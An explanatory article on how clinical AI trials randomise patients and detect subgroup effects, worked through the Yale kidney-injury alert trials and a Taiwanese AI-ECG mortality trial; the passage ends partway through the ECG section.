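# Randomising patients in clinical AI trials and the detection of subgroup effects

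## Why trials randomise patients, and why subgroup effects are hard to see

In a randomised trial of clinical AI, investigators randomly assign patients to receive care with or without the help of an AI system. The AI might read an electrocardiogram, estimate the risk of kidney failure or mark a suspicious patch on a mammogram. The trial is prospective if the investigators set up the comparison and then follow patients, instead of running the software on old records. They compare an outcome, such as deaths or missed cancers, between the two arms. Most trials report one headline number, the average effect, which is the mean difference in outcome over everyone in the trial.

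People vary in how they respond, so the average effect may describe some of them badly. *Assessing effect heterogeneity of a randomized treatment using conditional inference trees* (2019) makes this point about randomised experiments in general. An AI system could help older patients and do nothing for younger ones, or help in one hospital and do harm in another. Trialists call this a subgroup effect, or a heterogeneous treatment effect, and they call the associated characteristic, such as age or type of hospital, an effect modifier. Whether a trial can detect a subgroup effect depends on how many patients it has and what exactly it assigned at random.

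### What chance assigns

Clinical AI mostly affects patients through someone else, whereas a drug acts directly on the patient who takes it. For example, software flags a blood result, and a doctor reads the flag and decides whether to order a scan. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, build their advice on trial design around this separation between the person who receives the help and the person whose outcome is measured. Because of this separation, a trial that finds no effect is ambiguous, since the AI's advice may have been poor, or clinicians may have received good advice in a form they could not use. The clinician also treats many patients during the trial and remembers the earlier ones.

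Investigators have to choose a unit of randomisation, which is what the trial assigns to an arm by chance. With patient-level randomisation, each patient is assigned separately, and one clinician usually treats patients in both arms. With cluster randomisation, all the patients of a clinician, ward or hospital go to the same arm. Trials can also randomise periods of time, for instance by choosing at random whether the AI is on or off each week. In a stepped-wedge design, every hospital starts without the AI and adopts it on a randomly assigned date.

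The case for randomising patients is strong and largely practical. Pletcher, Flaherman and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Electronic Health Record Interventions*, illustrate it with a trial at their own institution. The trial tested a set of recommended orders for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. The record system added these orders to the admission form whenever a statistical model indicated that the patient probably had COPD. The investigators first considered randomising the admitting teams, but the health record did not fully specify who belonged to which team, and the teams were few and differed considerably. Randomising clinicians would have kept each clinician to one version of the form, but would have given the trial fewer units. The investigators chose to randomise individual hospital admissions and planned to account for any influence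 between the arms in the analysis.

Randomising 2,000 patients individually tends to balance age, severity of illness and unmeasured factors between the arms, but randomising a handful of teams or hospitals does not. If a trial divides six hospitals at random into two arms of three, the two largest will be in the same arm 40% of the time.

Precision is another reason to randomise patients. Patients of the same doctor or hospital tend to have similar outcomes, and the intracluster correlation measures the share of variation in outcomes that lies between these clusters. The higher it is, the less precision each extra patient adds to a cluster-randomised trial. Patient-level randomisation mostly avoids this loss of precision because it compares patients of the same doctor with each other.

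Wang and Baiocchi note that a patient's assignment can be stored in the electronic health record as another attribute or derived from an existing number, such as whether the medical record number is odd or even. Pletcher and colleagues advise against the odd-even method because staff can predict it, and prefer a random-number generator. Either way, the record system can enrol the patient, assign the arm and show or hide the AI's output without any work by ward staff. Hospitals are still developing this approach. In *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine*, Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) present a randomisation tool meant to be transferable between health systems. Assigning clinicians instead of patients is more complicated, because a patient in hospital may see an admitting doctor, a night doctor and two specialists within a day. If these doctors are in different arms, it is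 unclear which arm the patient is in.

The need for consent can also lead investigators to randomise individual patients. Heagerty, in *Choosing Between Cluster and Individual Randomization*, describes HiLo, a trial of phosphate targets for people on dialysis that began by randomising whole dialysis facilities. Patients had to give consent, and the dieticians knew which arm their facility was in. After enrolling more than 500 patients, a tenth of the target, the investigators saw that patients in one arm were more willing to join than patients in the other, and they switched to randomising individuals.

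Heagerty would favour randomising clusters when the intervention works at the level of the organisation, or when staff would find it hard to change their behaviour from one patient to the next. Clinical AI can fit this description rather well. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to match the unit of randomisation to how one participant's treatment can affect another's outcome.

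How common each unit of randomisation appears depends heavily on which trials are counted. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials, published between January 2023 and June 2026, in which people made repeated decisions with an algorithm's help. Of these, 189 (69%) randomised the decision-maker, 52 (19%) randomised the single decision, which in a clinic usually means the patient, and 11 (4%) randomised clusters of decision-makers. Another 21 compared people before and after they saw the algorithm's advice, without randomising, and one did not specify its design. The 19% may understate how common patient-level randomisation is in clinical trials, because three quarters of the 274 trials took place in a laboratory or used written case vignettes, where there is no patient to randomise, and only 149 were about medicine. The figures are also approximate, because an AI tool did the search, the screening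 and the first round of data extraction, and the one human reviewer had to correct the unit of randomisation 64 times.

The mix is different in live care. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)*, found that among 106 trials of decision support inside health records, 52% randomised clusters, 25% clinicians and 23% patients. Their search ended in April 2022, and most of the tools were alerts that reminded clinicians of a guideline. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, lists only four as cluster trials, but it labels most of the others "parallel-group", which does not specify the unit randomised. Randomising patients is common in trials of AI in live care but far from universal, though none of these reviews reports exactly how often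 it happens.

### When an effect differs between groups

An AI system's effect can differ between subgroups in size or in direction. If the system prevents many missed diagnoses in older patients and a few in younger ones, the effect differs only in size, and a hospital loses little by using it for everybody. A difference in direction matters more, because if the system helps older patients but harms younger ones, the hospital should withhold it from the younger ones.

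Whether an effect differs in size between subgroups can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose an AI system cuts the risk of a missed diagnosis by a fifth in everyone. Patients who start with a 20% risk go down to 16%, a gain of four percentage points, and patients who start at 5% go down to 4%, a gain of one point. There is no subgroup effect on the relative scale, but the high-risk patients gain four times as much on the absolute scale. Clinicians would have to use the AI on 25 of them to prevent one missed diagnosis, compared with 100 of the low-risk patients. Both descriptions are correct, but the absolute one is usually more useful for deciding where to spend money. A difference in direction doesn't depend on the scale, because if risk rises in one group and falls in another, it does so on both.

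The most common mistake in reading subgroup results is to test each subgroup separately and compare whether the results are significant. In a made-up trial with 2,000 older and 2,000 younger patients, doctors use the AI for half of each group. Among older patients, they miss 24% of diagnoses without the AI and 20% with it, a reduction of 4 percentage points (standard error 1.85, p = 0.03). Among younger patients, they miss 24% without it and 21% with it, a reduction of 3 points (standard error 1.87, p = 0.11). Comparing these p-values could lead a reader to conclude that the AI works only in older patients, even though the two reductions differ by only 1 point.

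But the two gains differ by only one point. The standard error of that difference is √(1.85² + 1.87²), or 2.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +6 and the p-value is 0.70. The data are also compatible with younger patients gaining more. This calculation is an interaction test, which tests whether the effect differs between subgroups. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)*, the protocol for a review of how trials handle subgroups, also criticises separate tests because they don't address whether chance could explain the gap between the groups. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the standard reporting guideline for randomised trials, recommends that investigators report the estimated difference between subgroup effects with its confidence interval, not only a p-value.

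Researchers have been slow to adopt formal interaction tests. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor* gathers four reviews of published trials, in which the share reporting such a test was 13% in 1985, 43% in 1997, 6% for 2000 to 2003 and 27% for 2005 to 2006. The reviews looked at different sorts of trials, so the rises and falls probably mean little.

### The price of an interaction test

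Interaction tests need many patients, and a short calculation shows how many. If a trial splits N patients equally between two arms, and the outcome has the same standard deviation σ in every group, the mean of each arm has variance σ²/(N/2). The estimated average effect is the difference between the two means, so its variance is 4σ²/N.

Now pick out a subgroup that makes up a share q of the patients, again with half in each arm. The effect inside it rests on qN patients and has variance 4σ²/(qN). The effect in everybody else has variance 4σ²/((1−q)N). No patient belongs to both groups, so the variance of the difference between the two effects is the sum:

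4σ²/N × (1/q + 1/(1−q)) = 4σ²/N × 1/(q(1−q))

The estimated difference between subgroup effects therefore has a variance 1/(q(1−q)) times that of the estimated average effect, where q is the subgroup's share of patients. This factor is 4 when the two groups are the same size and about 11 when the subgroup contains 10% of patients.

The interaction may also be smaller than the average effect. A test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, depends on the true effect divided by its standard error. If the interaction is r times the average effect, a trial needs 1/(r²q(1−q)) times as many patients to test the interaction with the same power as the average effect.

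| Subgroup's share of patients | Variance, relative to the average effect | Patients needed if the interaction is half the average effect | If it equals the average effect | If it is twice the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 16 times | 4 times | the same number |
| 20% | 6.3 times | 25 times | 6.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 11 times | 44 times | 11 times | 2.8 times |

The statistician Andrew Gelman made the 16 in the top row well known with *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). He calculated that a trial of ordinary size, with an 80% chance of detecting its average effect, has about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size, because only estimates much larger than the true effect reach statistical significance.

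This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the interaction is half as large as the average effect, and readers pressed Gelman on it. Gelman's 2023 follow-up calls it a reasonable baseline for a treatment whose effect is fairly stable, for example 25 in one group and 15 in the other. If the effects are 30 and 10, estimating the interaction takes only 4 times as many patients as estimating the average. If they are 40 and 0, it takes no more patients, and Gelman doubts that anyone would then care much about the average. Clinical AI may well produce some of these large interactions, because a flag on a subtle fracture is very useful, but only to doctors who would have missed it.

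A trial can miss even a large interaction when the subgroup is small. Suppose an AI system helps 90% of patients by 5 points and harms the other 10% by 5 points. The average effect is a gain of 4 points, and the interaction, which is the difference between the effects in the two groups, is 10 points. A trial with 80% power to detect the average effect has only about a 55% chance of detecting the interaction, even though the interaction is two and a half times as large.

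Testing many subgroups raises the chance of a false positive. At the usual threshold, each test of a characteristic that makes no difference has a 5% chance of being significant. With three independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, and with ten it is 40%. *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine* reports simulated trials in which three irrelevant characteristics produced at least one false positive about 14% of the time, while the chance of detecting the one real subgroup effect was often near 10%.

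If one in five of the characteristics that investigators test really modifies the effect, then 1,000 tests with 10% power and a threshold of 0.05 will find 20 of the 200 real modifiers and 40 false ones, so two thirds of the significant findings will be wrong. Some trialists loosen the threshold to 0.10 for fear of missing a real effect, and others tighten it because they run many tests. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* accepts either 0.05 or 0.10 if the investigators keep the list of subgroups short and report how many false positives to expect from it. But no threshold makes up for having too few patients. It helps more to name a few subgroups in the protocol, with the expected direction of each effect, before anyone has seen the data. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews*, written by reviewers who support the US Preventive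 Services Task Force, includes this among the things readers should check.

In clinical AI trials, the patients whom the AI flags nearly always belong on that list, because the software itself creates this subgroup. In the COPD trial, the model ran before randomisation, and only patients with a likely diagnosis entered. Pletcher and colleagues point out that the model could instead have run after randomisation, with every admitted patient in the trial. This would have tested the whole system, including the patients whom the model misses, but it would have diluted the effect. If an AI system flags one patient in ten and changes nothing for the others, the average effect is a tenth of the effect in flagged patients, and a trial of all patients needs about 100 times as many patients to detect it as a trial of flagged patients alone. Comparing only the flagged patients in the two arms reduces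 this to ten times as many. This comparison requires a silent score in the control arm, which is an AI output that the system computes and stores but does not show to the clinician.

### What randomising patients guarantees, and what can still go missing

Randomising individual patients also randomises them within any subgroup defined by a characteristic fixed before assignment, such as women, patients over 80 or the patients of one hospital. The comparison within each subgroup is therefore a small randomised trial, and it is unbiased as long as there is no spillover, meaning influence of the AI on patients assigned to go without it. The result can still be inaccurate, because the two arms of a subgroup of 40 people may differ by chance. The comparison may also be biased in groups that form after assignment, such as patients whose doctor followed the AI's advice. Even when the effect within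 each subgroup is estimated without bias, randomisation does not show why the effects differ. If older patients gain more, the cause may be their age or something associated with it, because age was not randomised.

A trial can satisfy all of this and still miss a subgroup effect, and the remedy depends on the cause.

The most common cause is probably too few patients, as in the table above. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* summarises an earlier review of 39 randomised trials of AI-assisted tools. Small samples limited the findings in 85% of the trials, and about 18% lacked adequate power even for their main analysis. Enrolling more patients or analysing several trials together would solve this.

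Enrolling more patients does not help much when the effect depends on a characteristic of the clinician or hospital. Over half of those 39 trials ran at a single centre, so they could not reveal differences between centres. Even a trial with several hospitals has few of each type. Suppose a trial has three teaching and three non-teaching hospitals, and the true effect varies among hospitals of the same type with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The difference between the two types then has a standard error of at least √(2²/3 + 2²/3), or 1.6 points, however many thousands of patients each hospital enrols. The same problem makes it hard to interpret a trial of kidney-injury alerts at Yale, which found no average effect but more deaths at two of its hospitals.

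There are good reasons to expect such differences. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) stress that predictive AI depends on local patients, data and routines, and criticise conventional trials for averaging over these conditions to produce one overall estimate. Investigators often have not recorded the data they would need to look for differences. Of the 106 trials that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 22% tabulated the characteristics of the clinicians who used the tool, and 7% broke down the results by type of user.

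Spillover, which trialists also call contamination, is a different problem because it changes the comparison itself. Suppose an AI system improves junior doctors' decisions by 6 points and senior doctors' by 2. If the juniors learn from it and carry half of their improvement over to their control patients, while the seniors carry over none, the trial will measure an improvement of 3 points for juniors and 2 for seniors. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 1, and because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, detecting it takes 16 times as many patients. Even a trial that large would estimate the gap at 1 point instead of 4.

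## Kidney-injury alerts at Yale: no average effect, more deaths at two hospitals

Acute kidney injury is a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It affects about 15% of hospital patients and causes no symptoms, and clinicians record fewer than half of cases. Many American health systems and Britain's National Health Service have therefore introduced software that alerts clinicians when a blood test suggests kidney injury. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested one of these alerts on 6,030 adult inpatients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. The trial, called ELAIA-1, ran from March 2018 to December 2019.

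The alert used a fixed rule, not machine learning. It fired when a patient's creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or reached 1.5 times its lowest level of the previous seven days. But a trial of an AI alert can have the same design, in which software checks the patient's record, randomisation determines whether clinicians see the output, and patients benefit only if clinicians respond usefully. Machine-learned kidney alerts also exist. *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* describes a risk score that predicts a doubling of creatinine before the injury develops.

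The alert used the same fixed definition of kidney injury at every hospital, so any difference in its effect between hospitals was probably due to the patients, the clinicians or chance. With a machine-learned score, a difference could also arise because the score was less accurate at some hospitals.

### Shown and silent alerts

When a clinician opened the chart of a patient who met the rule, the record system automatically enrolled the patient and assigned them at random to one of two arms. In the alert arm (3,059 patients), a pop-up appeared each time a clinician authorised to write orders opened the chart. Clicking to agree or disagree with the diagnosis silenced it for 48 hours. The pop-up linked to a standard set of tests but gave no advice specific to the patient. In the usual-care arm (2,971 patients), the system logged the alert but did not display it.

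The shown and silent alerts together numbered 226,316 and reached 3,632 clinicians, a median of seven per patient. The investigators randomised patients because the clinicians looking after an inpatient change throughout the stay. The drawback was that clinicians who learned from the pop-ups to look for kidney injury might also have looked for it in patients whose alerts were silent.

Wilson and colleagues calculated that 2,512 patients per arm would give a 90% chance of detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 24.5% to 19.6%, then added 20% to the sample to allow for spillover. They acknowledge that a larger sample does not remove the bias towards finding no effect, and only improves the chance of detecting whatever effect is left. Enrolling 20% more patients makes up for losing only about 9% of the effect (1 − 1/√1.2). If spillover had halved the effect, the trial would have needed four times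 as many patients.

The investigators also tested whether the effect faded the longer the alerts ran, and found no evidence that it did (P = 0.90). This is only mildly reassuring, because the test is an interaction test with the usual low power, and it could easily miss learning that took place in the first few weeks.

The primary outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. It occurred in 21.3% of patients in the alert arm and 20.9% in the usual-care arm, a relative risk of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13), so the alert appeared neither to help nor to harm patients on average. Clinicians responded slightly to the alerts. They recorded kidney injury in 70.0% of patients with the alert and 63.0% without it, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% and 34.8% respectively. They called in a kidney specialist equally often in both arms. The effect was much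 the same across the patient subgroups that the investigators had planned to examine, including those defined by age, sex, race and intensive care.

### How the harm disappeared into the average

Two of the six hospitals were non-teaching hospitals, with 765 patients between them, 13% of the total. There, the primary outcome occurred in 24.3% of patients with the alert and 16.3% without it, a relative risk of 1.49 (1.12 to 1.98). Deaths accounted for most of the difference. With the alert, 59 of 379 patients died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without it (8.6%). In the four teaching hospitals, the relative risks were 0.97 for the primary outcome and 0.89 for death, both compatible with no effect. Interaction tests comparing the two types of hospital gave P = 0.006 for the primary outcome and P = 0.001 for death.

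The average effect is the mean of the effects in the two types of hospital, weighted by their share of patients. Subtracting the non-teaching hospitals from the totals gives the figures for the teaching hospitals, and the calculation then looks like this:

| Outcome and hospitals | Share of patients | With alert | Without alert | Difference (points) | Contribution to the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
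| Primary outcome, non-teaching | 12.7% | 24.3% | 16.3% | +8.0 | +1.0 |
| Primary outcome, teaching | 87.3% | 20.9% | 21.6% | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Primary outcome, all | 100% | 21.3% | 20.9% | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Death, non-teaching | 12.7% | 15.6% | 8.6% | +7.0 | +0.9 |
| Death, teaching | 87.3% | 7.9% | 9.0% | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Death, all | 100% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the non-teaching hospitals, about 27 more patients died in the alert arm than expected from the usual-care death rate, while in the teaching hospitals about 28 fewer died. The difference in the teaching hospitals may well be luck, but it offset the extra deaths in the non-teaching hospitals and made the two arms' overall death rates identical.

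The harm would have been hard to detect even without this coincidence. If the alert had done nothing in the teaching hospitals, an 8-point harm in 13% of patients would have raised the average by one point. The standard error of the average effect was about one point, so the trial had roughly a 16% chance of detecting such a rise. For an 80% chance, it would have needed more than 50,000 patients.

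### How the investigators came to look

Wilson and colleagues added a test for differences between hospitals to the protocol on 4 May 2018, about five weeks after the first patient enrolled, because the trial's executive committee suspected that the effect might vary by site. They used no trial data to make this decision, and the alerts were not yet running at the hospitals where harm later appeared. When the trial ended, the test gave borderline evidence of differences among the six hospitals (P = 0.05). The investigators then looked for an explanation and found that teaching status, but not patient characteristics, accounted for the differences.

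An external safety board reviewed the trial four times while it was running, including one formal interim analysis at half recruitment. The guidelines called for stopping if the interim analysis showed harm with a P value of 0.005 or less. None of the reviews analysed the hospitals separately, so the board could not have noticed extra deaths at some hospitals if fewer deaths at others offset them.

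Separate analyses might not have stopped the trial either. By the end, the difference in deaths at the non-teaching hospitals had a P value of 0.003, which is below the threshold. With half as many patients and the same death rates, it would have been about 0.03, which is above it. The board would also have needed a reason to group those two hospitals. Splitting the data would most likely have given an early warning, which could have prompted a closer look at the two hospitals or an additional interim analysis. It would have added few false alarms, since testing each of six hospitals at a threshold of 0.005 gives about a 3% chance of at least one per review.

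### What two hospitals can show about others

The trial provides much better evidence about whether the alert harmed patients at these two hospitals than about whether the alert would harm patients at non-teaching hospitals in general, because the trial randomised patients within each hospital.

Some evidence suggests that the harm at the two hospitals was real. In the two years before the trial, 8.6% of their patients with kidney injury died within 14 days, the same as in the usual-care arm. The gap therefore came from an unusually high death rate in the alert arm, not an unusually low one in the usual-care arm. Adjusting for how ill the patients were at the start reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31), which suggests that the alert arm had sicker patients by chance, but that this explained only part of the gap.

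The size of the effect is harder to believe. At the two hospitals, seven more patients in every hundred died with the alert than without it, yet across the whole trial the alert changed the main recorded actions, such as ordering fluids or noting the diagnosis, in only about two to seven patients in every hundred. Unless clinicians at the two hospitals reacted far more strongly, or in ways that the investigators did not measure, nearly every change in care would have had to be fatal. The true harm, if there was any, was probably smaller than the estimate, as is usual when a small subgroup produces a significant result.

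How well the result generalises to other non-teaching hospitals depends on the number of hospitals studied. The alert's effect on the primary outcome differed by 8.6 points between non-teaching and teaching hospitals, with a standard error of 3.1 points. That standard error does not include variation among hospitals of the same type. If the true effect varies among them with a standard deviation of τ, the variance of the difference grows by τ²/2 for the two non-teaching hospitals and τ²/4 for the four teaching hospitals. If τ is 3 points, the standard error rises to 4.1 points and the P value to about 0.03. If τ is 5 points, they rise to 5.3 points and about 0.10.

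Two non-teaching hospitals are too few to estimate τ with any confidence, but a later trial suggests that τ is not zero. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) tested a different kidney alert at only the four teaching hospitals. The alert's effect differed between these hospitals (P = 0.03), so an alert can apparently have different effects at hospitals of the same type.

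The weakness also shows up without any assumption about τ. There are 15 ways to pick two hospitals out of six, so even if the two non-teaching hospitals had the two worst results, this would happen by chance about 7% of the time (one in 15).

Teaching status may also be a proxy for another difference between the hospitals. The two non-teaching hospitals enrolled the fewest patients, were both suburban, and started the alerts after the trial had begun elsewhere. Any of these differences, or an unrecorded one, could be the true effect modifier. Wilson and colleagues call it premature to attribute the harm to the hospitals' non-teaching status.

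### How credible is the subgroup effect?

Trialists have published many lists of criteria for deciding whether to believe a subgroup effect. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, counted 30 earlier sets and found that none had gone through rigorous development or testing by users. Their own instrument, ICEMAN, came out of a literature survey, discussions among 15 experts and trials with 17 users. It has five core questions for a randomised trial, and each answer raises or lowers the credibility of the claim. The questions apply to the Yale trial as follows:

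| ICEMAN question | Teaching status in ELAIA-1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the investigators correctly predict the direction? | They planned a test between hospitals but predicted no direction, and they split the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results | Definitely no |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | An earlier trial at one other centre had slightly more deaths with alerts (7.7% v 7.1%, P = 0.58), but could not compare types of hospital | Little or no support |
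| Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? | P = 0.006 for the primary outcome and 0.001 for death | Chance may not explain the first and is unlikely to explain the second |
| Did they test few effect modifiers, or allow for the number? | They tested six patient characteristics, the hospital and teaching status, and did not adjust the confidence intervals | Probably no |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut points? | Teaching status has no cut point | Does not apply |

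The instrument's manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, uses ISIS-2, a large trial of aspirin, to illustrate the danger of choosing subgroups after seeing the results. The ISIS-2 investigators provocatively divided patients by star sign, and aspirin appeared slightly harmful to those born under Gemini or Libra. Teaching status is a far more plausible modifier than star sign, and the Yale investigators were already looking for differences between hospitals, but they chose this particular split because it fitted the results.

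The manual usually limits the overall rating to moderate if one answer definitely lowers credibility or two answers probably lower it. The Yale finding meets both conditions, so a rating of low seems fair. This rating corresponds to a 25% to 50% chance that the subgroup effect is real. The developers concede that their thresholds are arbitrary, and someone who gave more weight to the P value of 0.001 for deaths could reasonably choose moderate.

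ICEMAN may even overstate the credibility of this subgroup effect. Its version for meta-analyses, which combine several trials, includes a question about whether a comparison between trials is based on a large number of trials. The version for single trials has no equivalent question about hospitals, although comparing two hospitals with four others has the same problem of small numbers.

A known mechanism would make the finding more believable, but Wilson and colleagues did not find a clear one. They suspected that the alert led clinicians to give too much intravenous fluid, but accounting for fluids did not explain the deaths. Neither did drug exposures, specialist consultations, the type of clinician who received the alert or the number of other alerts clinicians received. "We don't have one clear culprit", Wilson said in a Yale University news release, which Medical Xpress republished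 as *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks*. Other suggestions, none of which the trial could confirm, include distraction from more important care, pressure to act after a warning, and that smaller hospitals may lack the safety systems of large teaching hospitals.

The investigators describe the result inconsistently. *Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020), an abstract that accompanied the trial data, cites "signals of harm in non-teaching hospitals" as a reason to re-evaluate kidney alerts. The corresponding sentence in the published article's abstract refers only to effects that differed across centres. The article calls the result hypothesis-generating, but also states that the assumption of minimal risk, which the ethics boards had relied on to waive patients' consent, "proved incorrect". The second statement is stronger than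 the evidence supports.

Whether a hospital should use this alert hardly depends on who is right. When a subgroup finding has low credibility, ICEMAN advises applying the overall estimate to every subgroup while noting the uncertainty. The overall estimate was no benefit, so even a hospital that dismisses the harm has little reason to install the alert. NephJC (2021), an online journal club for kidney specialists, reached much the same conclusion and suggested that hospitals stop these alerts for now. The decision would be much harder if an AI system helped patients on average but appeared to harm them at two of six hospitals.

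### What later kidney trials found

The alert in the second Yale trial, ELAIA-2, gave clinicians a specific action to consider by naming drugs that can affect the kidneys and linking to the screen for stopping them. The drugs were anti-inflammatory painkillers, a group of blood-pressure drugs, and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. Among 5,060 patients, clinicians stopped at least one of these drugs within a day for 61.1% of those with the alert and 55.9% of those without it. Worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death occurred in 23.1% of patients with the alert and 25.3% without it, a relative risk of 0.92 (0.83 to 1.01).

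Wilson and colleagues report a benefit among the 3,298 patients taking proton pump inhibitors, where the outcome occurred in 27% with the alert and 31% without it (P = 0.02). This P value comes from a test within one subgroup, but the published counts also allow an interaction test. Among the remaining 1,762 patients, the outcome occurred in 15.9% with the alert and 14.8% without it. The two effects differ by 5.1 percentage points, with a P value of about 0.03, but comparing them on the relative scale gives a P value of about 0.09. The evidence for a subgroup effect therefore depends on the scale, and proton pump inhibitors were one of three drug classes the investigators had planned to examine.

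The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Clinicians stopped proton pump inhibitors in 22% of patients taking them with the alert, compared with 17% without it, and the investigators estimate that stopping the drug accounted for only about 11% of the benefit. The alert also led clinicians to stop the blood-pressure drugs more often, with no visible effect on outcomes. Patients on proton pump inhibitors were sicker than the others, so they may simply have had more to gain from attention to their kidneys.

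In a third trial, a doctor and a pharmacist wrote recommendations for each patient in place of the automatic message, and the record system delivered them for a randomly chosen group of patients. *Data from: Early, individualized recommendations for hospitalized patients with acute kidney injury* (2026) gives the results for 4,003 patients at seven hospitals in two health systems. Clinicians carried out 33.8% of the delivered recommendations within a day. They also took 24.3% of the recommended actions when the recommendations were not delivered, so the advice changed what happened for only about one recommendation in ten. The outcome was no better with the advice (19.8%) than without it (18.4%).

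Wilson explained in a talk that an alert cannot work if the clinician already knows about the problem, does not care about it, has no specific action to take, or takes an action that makes no difference (summarised by Rethinking Clinical Trials in *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients*, 2025). Several of these conditions could easily vary between hospitals and clinicians, which is a reason to expect subgroup effects from alerts in general.

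Other teams have also mostly found changes in care without clear gains for patients. In China, *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* tested an alert combined with recommended treatments. More patients received the treatments, but their kidneys did no better. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies, six of them randomised trials, with 41,837 patients in total. The pooled relative risk of death was 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03). Patients with alerts had dialysis more often (relative risk 1.16), though the reviewers rate this result as very low certainty. Kidney injury was less likely to progress when the alert came with treatment advice. The review compared studies by design, follow-up period and whether the alert came with advice, but did not compare teaching with non-teaching hospitals.

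The Yale researchers have also tried to predict which patients benefit from alerts. Their method, uplift modelling, uses data from a randomised trial to estimate how much an alert would change each patient's outcome. An ordinary risk model estimates who is likely to do badly, but an alert may not help those patients. In an analysis that preceded ELAIA-1, alerts were associated with a 5.3% lower change in creatinine among patients with high predicted benefit and a 5.3% higher change among those with low predicted benefit. Older patients, women and people with lower creatinine tended to have higher predicted benefit.

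ELAIA-1 offers little support for this pattern, since the alerts' effect on clinical outcomes was similar across age, sex and baseline creatinine. The pattern could still be real, because the outcome was different and tests of one characteristic at a time can miss a combination that matters. A direct test would use the predictions to decide who gets an alert. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Learning Alerts for Acute Kidney Injury* lists a Yale trial with this aim as completed.

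None of this work settles what happened at the two non-teaching hospitals. The ELAIA-1 data are public, but one outside reanalysis, *Non-linear association between AKI alert detection rate by physicians and medical costs*, used them to study spending. ELAIA-2 was the best chance to repeat the comparison, because its investigators had planned to include both hospitals, with a separate interim analysis for them halfway through recruitment. The first interim analysis, at the teaching hospitals, showed no harm, but the ethics board still refused to let the trial expand. The refusal protected patients from a possible risk but also prevented the trial from testing whether the risk was real.

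## AI-read electrocardiograms in Taiwan: benefit among patients the AI flagged

The Yale kidney alerts followed a fixed rule and did not help patients on average. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert based on a machine-learned score in Taiwan, and fewer patients died in the arm that received it. The trial individually randomised 15,965 emergency patients and inpatients under the care of 39 physicians. A neural network used each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of death.

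In the alert arm, physicians could read the AI's report on each patient. If the AI scored a patient higher than 95% of the general population, they also received a warning by text message within minutes. The message did not prescribe a treatment. Chin Lin, who led the research, said in the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023) that the team had asked doctors to take the alerts seriously and decide on the best care themselves. In the control arm, the software scored the ECGs the same way, but physicians saw its output only after the trial, according to *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*, a news summary for AI practitioners.

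Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert arm and 4.3% in the control arm had died. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates in the two arms over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). Such a result is rare. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, the cardiologist Eric Topol had just reviewed 88 published randomised trials of medical AI, none of which had reducing deaths as its main aim.

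### Flagged and unflagged patients

The investigators had planned a separate analysis of patients whose score exceeded the threshold. Lin, Lin and Liu, in *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, a conference abstract about the trial, give the size of each group. Subtracting the flagged patients from the totals gives approximate figures for everyone else:

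| Patients | Alert arm | Control arm | Deaths, alert arm | Deaths, control arm | Difference (points) | Contribution to the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 709 | 688 | 16.0% | 23.0% | −7.0 | −0.6 |
| Not flagged | 7,292 | 7,276 | about 2.4% | about 2.5% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| All | 8,001 | 7,964 | 3.6% | 4.3% | −0.7 | −0.7 |

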